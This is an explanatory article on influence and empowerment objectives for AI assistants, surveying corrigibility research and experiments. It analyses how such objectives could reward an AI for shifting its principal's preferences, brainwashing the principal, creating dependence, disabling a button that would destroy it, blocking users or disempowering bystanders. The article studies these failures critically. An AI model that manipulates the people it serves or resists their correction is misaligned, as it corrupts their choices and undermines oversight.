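# How rewarding an AI for its principal's influence can pay it to manipulate the principal's preferences

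## What it means to reward an AI for a person's influence

An influence objective scores an artificial intelligence (AI) system by how much a particular person's choices affect what happens. That person is the AI's principal, a term from law and economics for someone on whose behalf an agent acts. A principal can also be a group, such as a company's board. The more familiar way to direct an AI is to describe good outcomes and score the AI for bringing them about. An influence objective instead scores the AI for preserving or enlarging the principal's ability to bring outcomes about, without specifying which outcomes are good.

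The idea owes a lot to work on corrigibility, which is an AI's readiness to let its principal correct, redirect or shut it down, without manipulating the principal. The term dates from a report by Eliezer Yudkowsky, Benja Fallenstein, Nate Soares and Stuart Armstrong, announced in *New paper* (2014) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. They called a system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction, even though rational agents have default incentives to resist shutdown and changes to their preferences. An AI can have these incentives without malice. If it scores points for filling orders, it has a reason to stay on because it can't fill orders once it is off, and the same applies to almost any other task.

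### Why influence and not satisfied preferences

People's values are hard to write down in advance because people cannot fully state them, and because they depend on context and change over time. For this reason, Ram Potham and Max Harms, in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025), propose instead training AI models whose one overriding objective is to empower a designated principal to guide, correct and control them.

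An AI could also learn a person's values instead of being given them. In an assistance game, the AI starts out uncertain about the person's utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how good the person considers it, and learns about it through interaction. This requires that a true utility function exists and that the AI can identify it. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, prefer not to rely on that, since other researchers have argued that human goals change and can't be determined from the evidence. The AI in their proposal forms no beliefs about which goal a person actually has. It still needs to know a lot, because it must model how people would behave given each goal they might have and how the world responds to actions.

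Potham and Harms give an example of how such an AI could reason without knowing what the principal wants. The AI finds a refrigerator door open. If it shuts the door and the principal wanted it open, little is lost, because the principal can open it again. If it leaves the door open and the principal had forgotten to close it, the food may spoil, which no later instruction can undo. So the AI shuts the door and tells the principal, in case the timing mattered.

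The other attraction is that developers can still correct their mistakes. If they give an AI a slightly wrong account of what people value, and the AI maximizes it, the AI has a reason to resist correction. Potham and Harms argue that an AI whose objective is to keep its principal in control has no such reason, because it preserves itself only as the principal's tool and a shutdown command overrides even that. If told to maximize a company's profits, it would ask about the timeframe and the permitted methods, and make sure that the principal could change or halt the objective later.

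A particular formula may not produce this behaviour. Heitzig and Potham expect an AI with the objective they propose to let a person pause it, unless pausing is too likely or would reduce that person's power too much. In most cases, however, they expect it to disable a button that would destroy it.

Some approaches to making an AI correctable do not rely on influence. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* uses five separate scores, for deference, access to the off switch, truthfulness, low impact and the task itself, and weights them so that higher-priority scores strictly dominate lower-priority ones. Heitzig and Potham hope instead that corrigibility, following social norms and keeping commitments will all emerge from a single objective.

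### The causal diagram

A policy is a rule that determines what an AI does, or with what probability it does it, in every situation it might meet. Measuring a policy's effect requires a baseline, and a common choice is the null policy, under which the AI does nothing. For example, the AI's effect on the principal's savings is the difference between the savings under its actual policy and what they would have been under the null policy. The second amount describes a counterfactual, which is how things would have gone if something had been different. All claims about influence involve counterfactuals. Saying that one person's vote decided an election, for instance, means that the result would have changed if that person had voted the other way.

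All the proposals can be placed on a diagram of four boxes, with an arrow from each to the next: environment, values, actions, outcomes. The environment is everything upstream of the principal's choice, including their upbringing, the news they read, the tools on their desk and whatever the AI has done so far. It shapes their values, meaning whatever makes them rank some outcomes above others, including passing preferences. Values lead to actions (someone who wants tea puts the kettle on), and actions lead to outcomes.

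A few arrows skip a box. The environment also affects which actions the principal can take and how well they work. And the principal's values can affect outcomes without any deliberate action by the principal, as when a friend notices someone shivering and shuts the window.

The AI can act on every part of this diagram. It can strengthen the arrow from actions to outcomes by carrying out instructions faithfully. It can strengthen the arrow from values to actions by explaining an option the principal had misunderstood, or weaken it by lying about the option. It can bring about outcomes by itself. It can also change what the principal wants by changing the environment that shapes the principal's values. Proponents of influence objectives would like the AI to improve the path from values through actions to outcomes, but nothing in the diagram limits it to doing that.

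### Getting what you want and deciding what happens

Suppose an AI controls the lamp in someone's study. It watches the room through a camera, predicts perfectly when the person would like light, and switches the lamp on and off accordingly. It has also disconnected the wall switch because the switch seemed unnecessary. The person now always has the light they want but has no influence over it. If they flipped the switch out of curiosity, nothing would happen. If they came to want something the camera could not detect, they would have no way to get it. Conversely, someone with a working switch has full influence over the lamp but can still turn it off by mistake and end up in the dark when they want light.

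In the diagram, the camera case follows the arrow directly from values to outcomes. It gets the highest score on a measure of satisfaction but should get zero on a measure of influence, because the person's actions make no difference.

Potham and Harms firmly favor influence in a less clear-cut case. A principal tells an AI to throw away all the food in a pantry, and the AI takes the tins that are still in date to a food bank. Many principals would be pleased, but Potham and Harms class this as a failure of corrigibility because the AI produced a result the principal did not expect while pursuing something other than the principal's power. One can see the point of the rule even if one disagrees with them about the tins. An AI that improves on its instructions whenever it judges that the principal would approve is relying on its own understanding of the principal's values, and an influence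 objective is meant to work when that understanding is wrong.

### Influence in bits

Several of the proposals borrow their measure of influence from information theory. The basic quantity is entropy, which expresses how uncertain something is. If *X* takes the value *x* with probability *p(x)*, its entropy in bits is

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\,\log_2 p(x)$$

A lamp that is equally likely to be on or off has an entropy of one bit, and a lamp that is always on has an entropy of zero. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces, on average, the uncertainty about another:

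$$I(A;S) = H(S) - H(S \mid A)$$

Here *A* is the person's action, *S* is the state of the world that follows, and the last term is the uncertainty about *S* that remains for someone who knows *A*.

Suppose the person sets the switch to "on" at random on half of all evenings. If the switch reliably controls the lamp, knowing its position reduces the lamp's entropy from one bit to zero, so the switch carries one bit of information about the lamp. If the switch is broken and a random timer lights the lamp on half of all evenings instead, knowing the switch's position leaves the entropy at one bit, so the switch carries no information. A switch that does the opposite of what it should one time in ten carries about 0.53 bits.

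The formula does not include what the person wants. A switch wired backwards, so that "on" turns the lamp off, also carries one full bit. The result depends on the person's habits as well as the wiring. Someone who wants the lamp on for nineteen evenings out of twenty, and uses a perfect switch accordingly, transmits only about 0.29 bits, because the lamp's state is easy to predict.

It therefore matters which of two quantities an AI maximizes. Channel-capacity empowerment is the largest mutual information between a person's actions and later states that any way of choosing actions could produce. For a perfect switch, it is one bit no matter who uses it. Effective empowerment is the mutual information that the person's actual behavior produces. In the last example, it is 0.29 bits.

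### Manipulation, and three suspected failures

A working off button does not make an AI corrigible if the AI can talk its principal out of ever pressing it. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, describe corrigibility as a requirement to follow a human overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing the overseer. Most of the difficulty is in defining "inappropriately". A good history lesson can change what people want, and a warning that the bridge ahead has collapsed will change which road they take, but few people would call either manipulation. Informally, an AI manipulates its principal when it determines what the principal will choose in a situation where the principal should be acting freely.

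A counterfactual test makes this a little more precise by asking whether the person would have chosen differently if they had cared about different things beforehand. Suppose someone asks an AI which of two flats to rent. If they would have ended up in the same flat whether they had first cared about quiet or a short commute, then the AI in effect picked the flat. The choice was still theirs if caring about quiet would have led them to the flat on the quiet street and caring about the commute would have led them to the one by the station.

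The word "beforehand" is important, though. An AI that first persuades everyone to care about the commute and then lets each of them choose fails the test as stated. It would pass if the test were based only on what people want when they sign the lease, since their choice follows perfectly from that.

An AI rewarded for its principal's influence may be able to raise its score by changing the principal's values and actions, because these are part of the world the AI acts on.

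- It could cause a preference shift, a change in what the principal wants, because some wants score better than others.
- It could make outcomes hinge on arbitrary choices, such as which shoe the principal puts on first, and so produce inflated influence, a rise in the measure that gives the principal no added ability to get anything they might care about.
- It could create dependence, a state in which the principal's power would fall sharply if the AI stopped, failed or turned against them.

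Heitzig and Potham themselves list strategic manipulation of human beliefs among the possible effects of their objective, and say that an incentive to reduce dependence would require an additional adjustment. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) also lists manipulation of beliefs. Both papers leave open whether such effects are undesirable, on the grounds that they occur only when they increase aggregate human power. That is a fair reply only if the formula measures the kind of power people have reason to care about and its value can't be inflated.

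### The positions and the questions that divide them

On the simplest view, an AI should maximize the information a person's actions carry about later states. This requires no stated goal, and researchers have tried versions of it in experiments. Heitzig and Potham favour goal-based power, which measures how many possible goals a person could attain, and how reliably. Harms has proposed value-based power, which measures how much better outcomes are, by a given set of values, when the person's action follows from those values than when it follows from other values. He takes the values from a reference distribution over hypothetical values, which the designer fixes in advance so that the AI's beliefs about what the principal really wants do not affect the measure. Other researchers focus more on protecting the principal's preferences than on measuring influence. They would penalize the AI for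 the preference shifts it causes, or design its objective so that it gains nothing by causing them.

These positions differ on four questions. The first is whether any choice of measure removes the reward for changing the principal. The second is whether it counts as influence when outcomes depend on choices the principal makes arbitrarily. The third is whether power that the principal can exercise only through the AI is the principal's own. The fourth is whether there is any baseline for the preferences the principal would have had without manipulation, since an AI that did nothing would still leave them exposed to manipulation by others.

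## The case for maximizing influence without naming a goal

Empowerment began as a theory of what drives animals, and it did not involve an assistant. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, looked for a single drive that would suit any creature, whatever its body or surroundings. They noticed that chimpanzees compete for status, that people work for money, and that good players of the board game Othello prefer positions with many available moves. Status, money and available moves all let you do more later, so they are worth having even before you know what you want. They suggested that an agent with no better idea of what to do should keep its options open.

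To put a number on this, they treated the agent's actions as a message and its later sensor readings as what arrives at the other end of the line. For an agent that takes $n$ actions in a row, starting at time $t$, channel-capacity empowerment is

$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{p(a^n)} I(A^n;\,S_{t+n})$$

Here $A^n$ is the sequence of actions, $S_{t+n}$ is the sensor reading after the last action, and $I$ is mutual information. The maximum is over all probability distributions $p(a^n)$ for choosing the sequence.

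When each action has only one possible outcome, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes the agent can reach. An agent on an endless grid that can stay put or step in four directions can reach 61 cells in five steps, so its empowerment is log₂ 61, or about 5.93 bits. An immovable box nearby blocks some routes and can lower this to 5.86. A box that the agent can push raises it to as much as 7.79, because two routes to the same cell may leave the box in different places. Klyubin and colleagues used the same formula throughout and never told the agent that boxes matter. They also point out that a dead agent has zero empowerment, since all its actions have the same effect, so an agent that maximizes empowerment avoids predators without a separate rule about them.

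The pushable box adds bits whether or not anyone cares where it ends up, which is a first hint that measured influence can be inflated. But because the measure doesn't depend on anyone's purpose, it also appeals to people who want to build assistants.

### Empowering someone else

Christoph Salge and Daniel Polani proposed in 2017 that robots use empowerment in place of Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, the fictional rules under which a robot must not harm people, must obey them, and must otherwise protect itself. A robot can't follow a rule against harm unless it knows what harm is. Loss of empowerment covers much of what counts as harm, because someone who is injured, locked in or dead can do less. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020), which Polani co-wrote and whose title is short for "assistance via empowerment", describes the proposal as a combination of the human's empowerment,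 the robot's own empowerment, and the human's influence over the robot's state. These correspond roughly to not harming people, self-protection and obedience.

Jacob Cannell makes a more ambitious case in his essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022). He starts from instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same means, such as knowledge, wealth, health and staying alive. If so, an AI that helps people secure these means benefits them whatever they value, so it does not need a detailed model of their values. In Cannell's words, it "simply needs to empower us".

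He sets the argument out as four claims, at least one of which must be true:

- instrumental convergence to empowerment is false in realistic environments;
- approximate empowerment is not a useful drive for a general AI;
- a general AI will not learn models of itself and of others;
- the difference between a selfish and an altruistic general AI comes down to whose empowerment it maximizes.

Cannell finds the first three hard to believe, which leaves the last. A selfish AI predicts how the future could go under various plans, locates itself in each predicted future, estimates how much it could do from there, and picks the plan with the highest estimate. An altruistic AI does the same but locates someone else in the predicted futures. He infers that almost any technical objection to an AI that empowers humans applies equally to an AI that empowers itself.

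The argument is clever, and it holds for computational difficulties, which both kinds of AI face, but not for manipulation. A self-empowering AI doesn't have to take anyone's wishes into account, so it has none to corrupt. When an AI empowers another person instead, that person has wishes of their own, which the AI can influence.

One of the readers who raised this in the discussion of the essay imagined two AIs. The first gathers resources on Monday and gives them to a person on Tuesday, which is good. The second spends Monday brainwashing the person into wanting more power, so that from Tuesday on they gather more resources themselves. Both leave the person more empowered. The reply was that an AI more capable than any human would do better to create the wealth directly than to brainwash someone into creating it. That is plausible for wealth, but it only concerns which method is more efficient,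 and the AI is still rewarded for brainwashing. An AI that can easily do both scores higher by doing both. And some kinds of power, such as political office, require a person who wants to pursue them.

Cannell is not very worried about values changing in general. He thinks the human values that differ most from empowerment are also the ones most likely to drift as people change, so the greater danger is an AI that locks them in. The "almost" in the title acknowledges that people also want things other than empowerment. Spending $100 on a good meal uses up a little empowerment for pleasure, and an AI that maximized only empowerment would always advise against it. He therefore claims only that empowerment approximates the long-term part of what people want, and he expects the short-term part to be much easier to model.

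Cannell recounts an early experiment by Franzmeyer and colleagues that shows a related failure. Their assistant tried to maximize the number of states that another agent, the leader, could reach in a simple grid world. It opened a door for the leader without any information about the leader's reward. If it planned far enough ahead, it also got out of the way so that the leader could walk down a tunnel to a large reward. With a shorter planning horizon, it blocked the tunnel and kept the leader from the reward, because the leader could reach few states from inside the tunnel.

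### What a person could do and what they actually do

Klyubin and colleagues stated that their measure concerns an agent's potential to change the world, which generally differs from the change it makes. They also assumed that the agent's actions do not depend on the state of the system around it, and described this as an agent with free will. In the earlier diagram, this assumption deletes every arrow from the environment, through the person's values, to the person's actions.

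Suppose an AI persuades someone never to press its off button. Channel-capacity empowerment stays the same, because the button still works and the formula covers every way of acting, including those the person will now never choose. Changing what someone wants therefore does not raise the score by itself, though it can do so indirectly, as in the brainwashing example, if the new wants lead the person into a position with more options. It does not lower the score either, so an AI that maximizes channel capacity has no reason to keep its principal's judgement intact.

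The assumption of free action also makes channel capacity overstate a person's influence. Cannell notes that some strings of characters, short enough for anyone to type today, would give the typist control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency. Measured by channel capacity, that money is practically yours already, even though you could never work out what to type. He suggests counting only the states that an agent can probably reach with its limited computing power. That seems right, but it means putting a model of how the person really thinks and behaves back into the formula.

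Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, do this by dropping the maximum altogether. Their measure is effective empowerment:

$$\mathcal{E}(\pi_H,\pi_R)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, I(a^H_t;\,s^+\mid s_t)\right]$$

The person follows policy $\pi_H$ and the assistant follows policy $\pi_R$. At time $t$ the state is $s_t$ and the person takes action $a^H_t$. The future state $s^+$ is the state at a randomly chosen later time step, with nearer steps more likely. The number $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the distant future counts. All the probabilities come from the policies the person and the assistant actually follow, so a researcher can estimate the result from a record of what happened.

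Suppose someone goes each morning to either the kitchen or the garden, with equal probability, and has no interest in the locked cellar. If the AI unlocks the cellar, channel-capacity empowerment rises from one bit to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Effective empowerment stays at one bit, so the AI gains nothing by unlocking doors the person will never open. Myers and colleagues regard this as an advantage, since the AI concentrates on states the person tries to reach. But the AI could also raise effective empowerment by making the person's habits more varied.

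Myers and colleagues also prove that under certain conditions effective empowerment puts a floor under how well people do by their own standards. If $\gamma$ is close enough to 1,

$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}}\;\le\;\frac{\beta}{e}\,\mathcal{J}$$

where $\mathcal{J}$ is the reward that people obtain, averaged over the goals they might have, $\beta$ expresses how reliably they choose better actions over worse ones, and $e$ is the base of natural logarithms. So if effective empowerment is high, the average reward can't be very low. The proof assumes that every state stays reachable and that people's goals are spread evenly over an extremely wide range. It also assumes that each person's goal stays the same throughout. In the long run, what someone does today carries information about where they will end up only because it reveals what they are after. An assistant that could replace the goal halfway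 would break this step, and the theorem gives no assurance about such an assistant.

Empowerment and goals can conflict even when the goals are stable. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that decides to have a child and so has fewer choices of where to go on holiday. Nobody would want an assistant to hinder them.

There may also be a limit to how much empowerment anyone should want. Sensorimotor AI's *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment (David Abel)* (2026) describes a proof by Abel that no agent can maximize both its empowerment and its plasticity, which is roughly how much its observations shape its actions. A person whose observations had no effect on their actions could not learn. But the proof concerns the maximum, and most people are probably far enough from it to gain some empowerment without becoming less able to learn.

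### Influence over the AI itself

A principal who can rearrange the furniture but can't reprogram the robot has plenty of empowerment and an incorrigible robot. Turner's policy-modification corrigibility, named after the AI safety researcher Alex Turner, therefore measures how much influence a person has over what the AI's policy will be at a later time:

$$\max_{p(\Pi^{\text{human}})} I(\pi^H_t;\,\pi^{AI}_n \mid s_t,\,\pi^{AI}_t)$$

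At time $t$, the person follows policy $\pi^H_t$ and the AI has policy $\pi^{AI}_t$. At the later time $n$, the AI has policy $\pi^{AI}_n$. The maximum is over all ways of drawing the person's policy from $\Pi^{\text{human}}$, the set of policies that the person is mentally capable of following. The measure is zero if the person can give the AI only one particular new policy, and one bit if they can reliably install whichever of two policies they choose. It falls to half a bit if the AI blocks half of those attempts at random and keeps its old policy in those cases.

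The formula compares policies, so an AI with a fixed rule to copy the person's movements gets no credit for doing so, even though the person controls every step it takes. The formula also responds to manipulation in a way that channel-capacity empowerment does not. If the AI could talk its overseer into installing the same new policy whatever the overseer's goal, the measure would drop to zero. But ordinary persuasion leaves the measure unchanged as long as the overseer can ignore the argument.

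An AI can score well on this measure while behaving terribly. It could do the opposite of every correction, or kill the overseer just before adopting the policy the overseer had asked for. It could also add many trivial settings for people to adjust, or manipulate people into changing it in many different ways. The measure was meant to quantify one aspect of corrigibility, and its inventor considers it unsafe as a target for a capable AI.

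### Estimating influence

An AI can calculate a person's influence exactly only in small worlds with known rules. A person with five possible actions can carry out almost ten million different sequences of ten actions, and the AI would need to know how the world responds to each one. Researchers therefore use approximations, which affect what the AI learns to do.

Du and colleagues used two approximations. On a grid, they simulated 1,000 random sequences of moves and took the logarithm of the number of distinct final arrangements. Counting does not work for a spacecraft, which almost never ends up in exactly the same place twice, so there they simulated ten random sequences and measured how widely the final positions varied.

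Myers and colleagues trained neural networks to distinguish the futures that really followed a situation from futures taken from elsewhere in the data. One network receives the person's latest action and another does not. The difference between their scores for a given future estimates

$$\log\frac{P(s^+\mid s,\,a^H)}{P(s^+\mid s)}$$

up to a constant. It is large when knowing what the person did makes the future much easier to predict, and its average is the mutual information. The assistant receives the difference as its reward at every step.

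For written text there is a shortcut. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, worked with large language models (LLMs), which generate text in small units called tokens. The information that a programmer's next token carries about the finished program cannot exceed the entropy of that token:

$$I(\ell^H_{n+1};\,\ell^+\mid \ell_{1:n})\;\le\; H(\ell^H_{n+1}\mid \ell_{1:n})$$

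Here $\ell_{1:n}$ is the text so far, $\ell^H_{n+1}$ is the programmer's next token and $\ell^+$ is the text to come. If an LLM can easily predict a passage, the programmer exercises little influence by typing it, and an assistant can take it over with little loss. Ellis and colleagues therefore cut off each training example where the passage became too improbable, and trained the assistant to write up to that point and then stop. The inequality justifies leaving predictable text to the assistant, but it does not show that the unpredictable text is where the programmer's choices matter, because a token can be hard to predict and make no difference to the program.

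### Tests in games

Du and colleagues first tested their assistant on a grid where heavy blocks trapped a simulated person, who always headed straight for a goal. The assistant could move the blocks but could not see the goal. They compared it with an assistant that tried to infer the goal from the person's movements. When the person started in the center, surrounded by four blocks, goal inference succeeded in every trial if there were two candidate goals and the true one was among them. Its success rate fell to 55% if the true goal was missing from the candidates, and to 50% if every cell was a candidate. The goal-inferring assistant sometimes put a block on the real goal, after which the person stood next to it and gave no further clues. The assistant that maximized empowerment succeeded in every trial, though the person needed 4.8 steps on average, compared with 2.57 when goal inference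 used the short, correct list.

This is good evidence for the position's central claim, that an assistant can help without knowing the goal and that a wrong guess about the goal can be worse than no guess. But the simulated person's goal and way of moving were fixed in advance. The assistant could not have changed what the person wanted, so the test could not have revealed manipulation.

Du and colleagues then recruited 20 people to play Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. An AI copilot shared the controls and continued to learn during play. Players landed successfully 33% of the time when the copilot's reward included a bonus for empowerment, and 17% of the time when it did not. With the bonus, they found parts of the task easier and reported more control over the lander, but the difference in reported control was not statistically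 significant after correction for the number of questions asked.

Most of the copilot's reward came from landing at the goal, whose location it couldn't see. The empowerment bonus had a weight of only 0.001. When the weight was too large, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, because a lander in stable flight has more options than one on the ground. The experiment therefore supports using empowerment to supplement a task reward, and gives some reason to worry about using it alone.

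This study came closest of the four to conditions in which manipulation could appear, because real people could adapt their play to a copilot that was learning from them. But the game placed the flags and counted the landings, so the players' goal could not change in any way that mattered.

Myers and colleagues tested their method on the same kind of grid with up to ten obstacles, and on Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare dishes together. On the harder grids, their assistant clearly beat Du and colleagues' older method, which did worse than an assistant acting at random. The Overcooked scores, where higher is better, were as follows:

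| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferring the reward | Method of Du and colleagues | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.00 | 60.33 | 36.71 | 59.36 |
| Coordination ring | 8.40 | 5.96 | 5.69 | 6.02 |
| Cramped room | 91.33 | 39.24 | 5.13 | 69.26 |

In the cramped room, the older method scored far below random behaviour, although it was also meant to increase the partner's influence. Apparently, assistance based on a poor estimate of influence can be worse than no assistance.

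The "human" cook was a program trained to imitate recorded play and then frozen, and its task was always to prepare dishes. The assistant therefore could not change its partner's preferences or style of play. Myers and colleagues write that they will also study a human who adapts alongside the assistant, but they report no results for one.

### Tests with programmers

Ellis and colleagues moved from games to code completion. They trained their assistants on 4,138 programming problems, each with one attempted solution. When an LLM played the programmer on 554 problems from a standard benchmark, the empowerment method raised the programmer's success rate by an average of 192% compared with using an assistant trained in the ordinary way on the same text.

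Eighteen people then solved a programming problem with each of two assistants, without knowing which was which. One had the empowerment training, and the other was the untrained model, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. Most participants (78%) said they would rather use the empowerment assistant. It made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 for the other, and participants accepted 8.08% of them, compared with 6.18%. They deleted an average of 9.56 characters from each suggestion they accepted from the empowerment assistant, and 12.91 from the other's. They also rated the empowerment assistant's suggestions as more relevant 61% of the time, but with so few people that could be chance.

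The empowerment assistant's suggestions were about half as long as the other's, so some of its appeal may have come from brevity. The simulations are better evidence on this point, because in them the method was also more successful than assistants trained or limited to give short completions.

Participants could change how they worked in response to the suggestions, but they had only 15 minutes with each assistant, and the problem and its test cases determined what counted as success. More importantly, the assistant did not learn from the participants. It was trained on existing text written by another LLM, so none of its suggestions affected anyone during training. An assistant trained this way has no opportunity to learn that changing its user can increase its reward. This is an advantage of the method, but it also means that the study doesn't show what an assistant would learn if it were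 rewarded for its users' later influence.

### Costs to other people

All the experiments so far involved one person and one assistant. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) added a bystander in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*. In their 5-by-5 grid worlds, a user and a bystander walk to goals that move elsewhere once reached, while an assistant shifts boxes to help the user. They count the assistant as disempowering the bystander if the bystander's empowerment over an episode is at all lower than it would have been with an assistant acting at random.

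They generated 100 layouts for each of four types of assistant, and trained assistants both to maximize the user's empowerment and to infer the user's goal and help with it. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment.

| What the assistant can do | Maximizing the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
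| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Yang and colleagues summarize this as a range of 27 to 96%, but for assistants that maximize empowerment the range is 27 to 56%. The 96% comes from an assistant that inferred goals and could freeze people, which it used to repeatedly stop the bystander from moving near the user. An assistant that maximized empowerment had less reason to do this, apparently because its estimate was already based on the bystander moving at random. The layouts also favored conflict somewhat, since the program that generated them always started the user where boxes could trap them.

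The harm was often a side effect of the assistant having no reason to be anywhere else. In one layout, an assistant that could only push boxes ended up standing on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode, while the bystander repeatedly tried to reach it. In another, the bystander started out trapped in a corner by a box, and the assistant never moved it because freeing the bystander did nothing for the user.

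In a preliminary experiment, Yang and colleagues rewarded the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment. Among 106 layouts in which the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, this improved the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user's reward fell significantly. The researchers chose to weight the two people equally, and they acknowledge that the measure doesn't determine how much each person's influence should count.

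The user and the bystander were both route-planning programs that never learned from the assistant's actions, and the environment assigned their goals. Yang and colleagues say they measure effective empowerment, but they estimate it by assuming that everyone moves at random, so the estimate would not have reflected a change in either program's goal even if one had been possible.

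## The case for counting the goals a person could reach

If freedom is only the absence of frustrated desires, you can free someone who wants to leave a locked room either by unlocking the door or by talking them out of wanting to leave. Isaiah Berlin (1969) rejected this definition in *Two Concepts of Liberty* because it implies that a tyrant who trained his subjects to want only what he allowed would have liberated them. Philosophers call the extreme case the contented slave, who no longer wants anything his master forbids but is still a slave. What Berlin called negative freedom depends roughly on which doors are open to you, including doors you have no wish to go through today.

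Governments have tried the tyrant's method. EBSCO's *Four Essays on Liberty by Isaiah Berlin*, a summary of the book that contains the lecture, describes Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union as both trying to remove the problems of liberty by removing people's desire for it. Like the tyrant, an AI rewarded for satisfied desires can either satisfy people's desires or get rid of the unsatisfied ones, and it has a reason to do whichever is easier.

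The economist Amartya Sen's capability approach applies a similar idea to welfare. It judges how well off people are by what they can do and be, not only by what they own or how satisfied they feel. A person who is fasting and a person who is starving may eat equally little, but only the first could choose to eat. Heitzig and Potham cite Sen as the inspiration for their measure of power. They try to count any condition of the world that a person might want, rather than use a list of fundamental capabilities, because such a list is hard to compile and an AI would need a deep understanding of human life to apply it.

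### From one goal to a score

In their formula, a goal is a set of states of the world. "The lamp is on" is the set of all states in which the lamp is on, whatever else is true of them. The AI goes through the possible goals one at a time, supposes that the person wants this one, and uses its models of the person and the world to work out how likely they would be to get it and how soon. The result is the person's capability for goal $g$ in state $s$:

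$$C_g(s)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s \text{ is in } g\\ 0 & \text{if everything ends at } s \text{ and } s \text{ is not in } g\\ \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[C_g(s')] & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $s'$ is the next state, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over what could happen next, and $\gamma$ makes later results count for less, as in effective empowerment. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, a goal the person would certainly reach in three steps has a capability of about 0.97. If they would reach it in three steps half the time, and otherwise never, its capability is half that.

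Heitzig and Potham derive part of this formula from axioms. For example, capability must be zero exactly when the person has no chance of reaching the goal, and it must rise when the prospects at the next step improve. Several formulas satisfy these axioms, and Heitzig and Potham say they chose the simplest.

Individual power adds up the capabilities:

$$W(s)=\log_2\sum_{g} C_g(s)^{\zeta}$$

The axioms also determine other parts of this formula. They require that all goals count equally and that adding an unreachable goal changes nothing, which leads to a sum with one term per goal. The logarithm makes power add up across unrelated parts of life. For example, someone who controls a lamp with two settings and a heater with four can bring about eight combinations, and so has three bits of power, one from the lamp and two from the heater.

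The exponent $\zeta$ (zeta) has to be greater than 1 because Heitzig and Potham want reliable control to count for more than unreliable control. Suppose one person can choose between two certain outcomes, and another can choose which of two fair coins to toss, with four different results possible. With $\zeta=1$, both sums are 2. With $\zeta=2$, the first person's sum is still 2, but the second person's is four times one quarter, or 1. Taking base-2 logarithms, the first person has one bit and the second has zero.

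One drawback is that the AI can increase a person's measured power while making the goal they want harder to reach. When $\zeta=2$, two goals that are each attainable half the time contribute 0.5 to the sum. If the AI makes the goal the person wants attainable only 10% of the time and the other 90%, they contribute 0.82.

The measure answers Berlin by leaving what the person wants out of the formula. An AI gains nothing by persuading the prisoner to love the room, because "outside" is still one of the goals and the prisoner still can't reach it. Heitzig and Potham consider a compromise in which the AI gradually learns which goals the person is likely to have and gives those more weight. That would make the AI more useful, but it would also bring back the problem of the contented slave, because the AI could raise its score by getting the person to want something easy.

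### Eight outcomes

Suppose there are eight possible outcomes, each of which is a goal, with no discount for delay and $\zeta$ equal to 2. The table gives the scores in bits.

| What determines the outcome | Channel capacity | Goal-based power | Goal-based power if the starting state is also a goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person's choice | 3 | 3 | 3.17 |
| Nothing, because it is always the same | 0 | 0 | 1 |
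| Pure chance | 0 | −3 | 0.17 |

In the first row, eight capabilities of 1 give log₂ 8, and in general $k$ goals that a person can attain for certain give log₂ $k$ bits. In the last row, each goal comes about one time in eight whatever the person does:

$$\log_2\left(8\times\left(\tfrac{1}{8}\right)^2\right)=\log_2\tfrac{1}{8}=-3$$

With $k$ possible outcomes, the score is log₂ $k$ if the person has all the power and −log₂ $k$ if nature has all of it. Heitzig and Potham see this symmetry around zero as a reason for choosing 2 as the exponent.

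The score is negative only because the person starts in a state that satisfies none of the goals. Another axiom rules this out by requiring every state to belong to at least one goal. The person has then always attained at least one goal, so their power can't fall below zero. The last column applies this axiom, and the order of the three cases stays the same.

Channel capacity is the same in the second and third cases, because the person's actions make no difference in either. Goal-based power rises if the AI replaces a lottery with a fixed result, even though the person has no more say than before. Heitzig and Potham want the AI to reduce uncertainty, and in real life people can often plan around something they know will happen. But in this example the person has nothing left to plan, so goal-based power includes something besides influence.

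### Why goals and not bits

Channel capacity can reward influence that nobody could use, as the pushable box in the previous section suggested. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) constructed a case in which this leads an AI to block everything a person might want. The person has four possible goals and three steps to reach one. The AI can either let them pursue their goals or block all four and give them a board of seven switches that don't affect any goal.

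With the board, the person can flip one of the seven switches or none at each step, which allows 8 × 8 × 8 histories, or 9 bits. If the AI lets the person pursue goals instead, they can reach one of four goals at one of three steps or reach none, which allows only 13 histories, or about 3.70 bits. An AI that maximizes channel capacity therefore gives the person the board. On the goal-based measure, every capability is 0 with the board and 1 without it.

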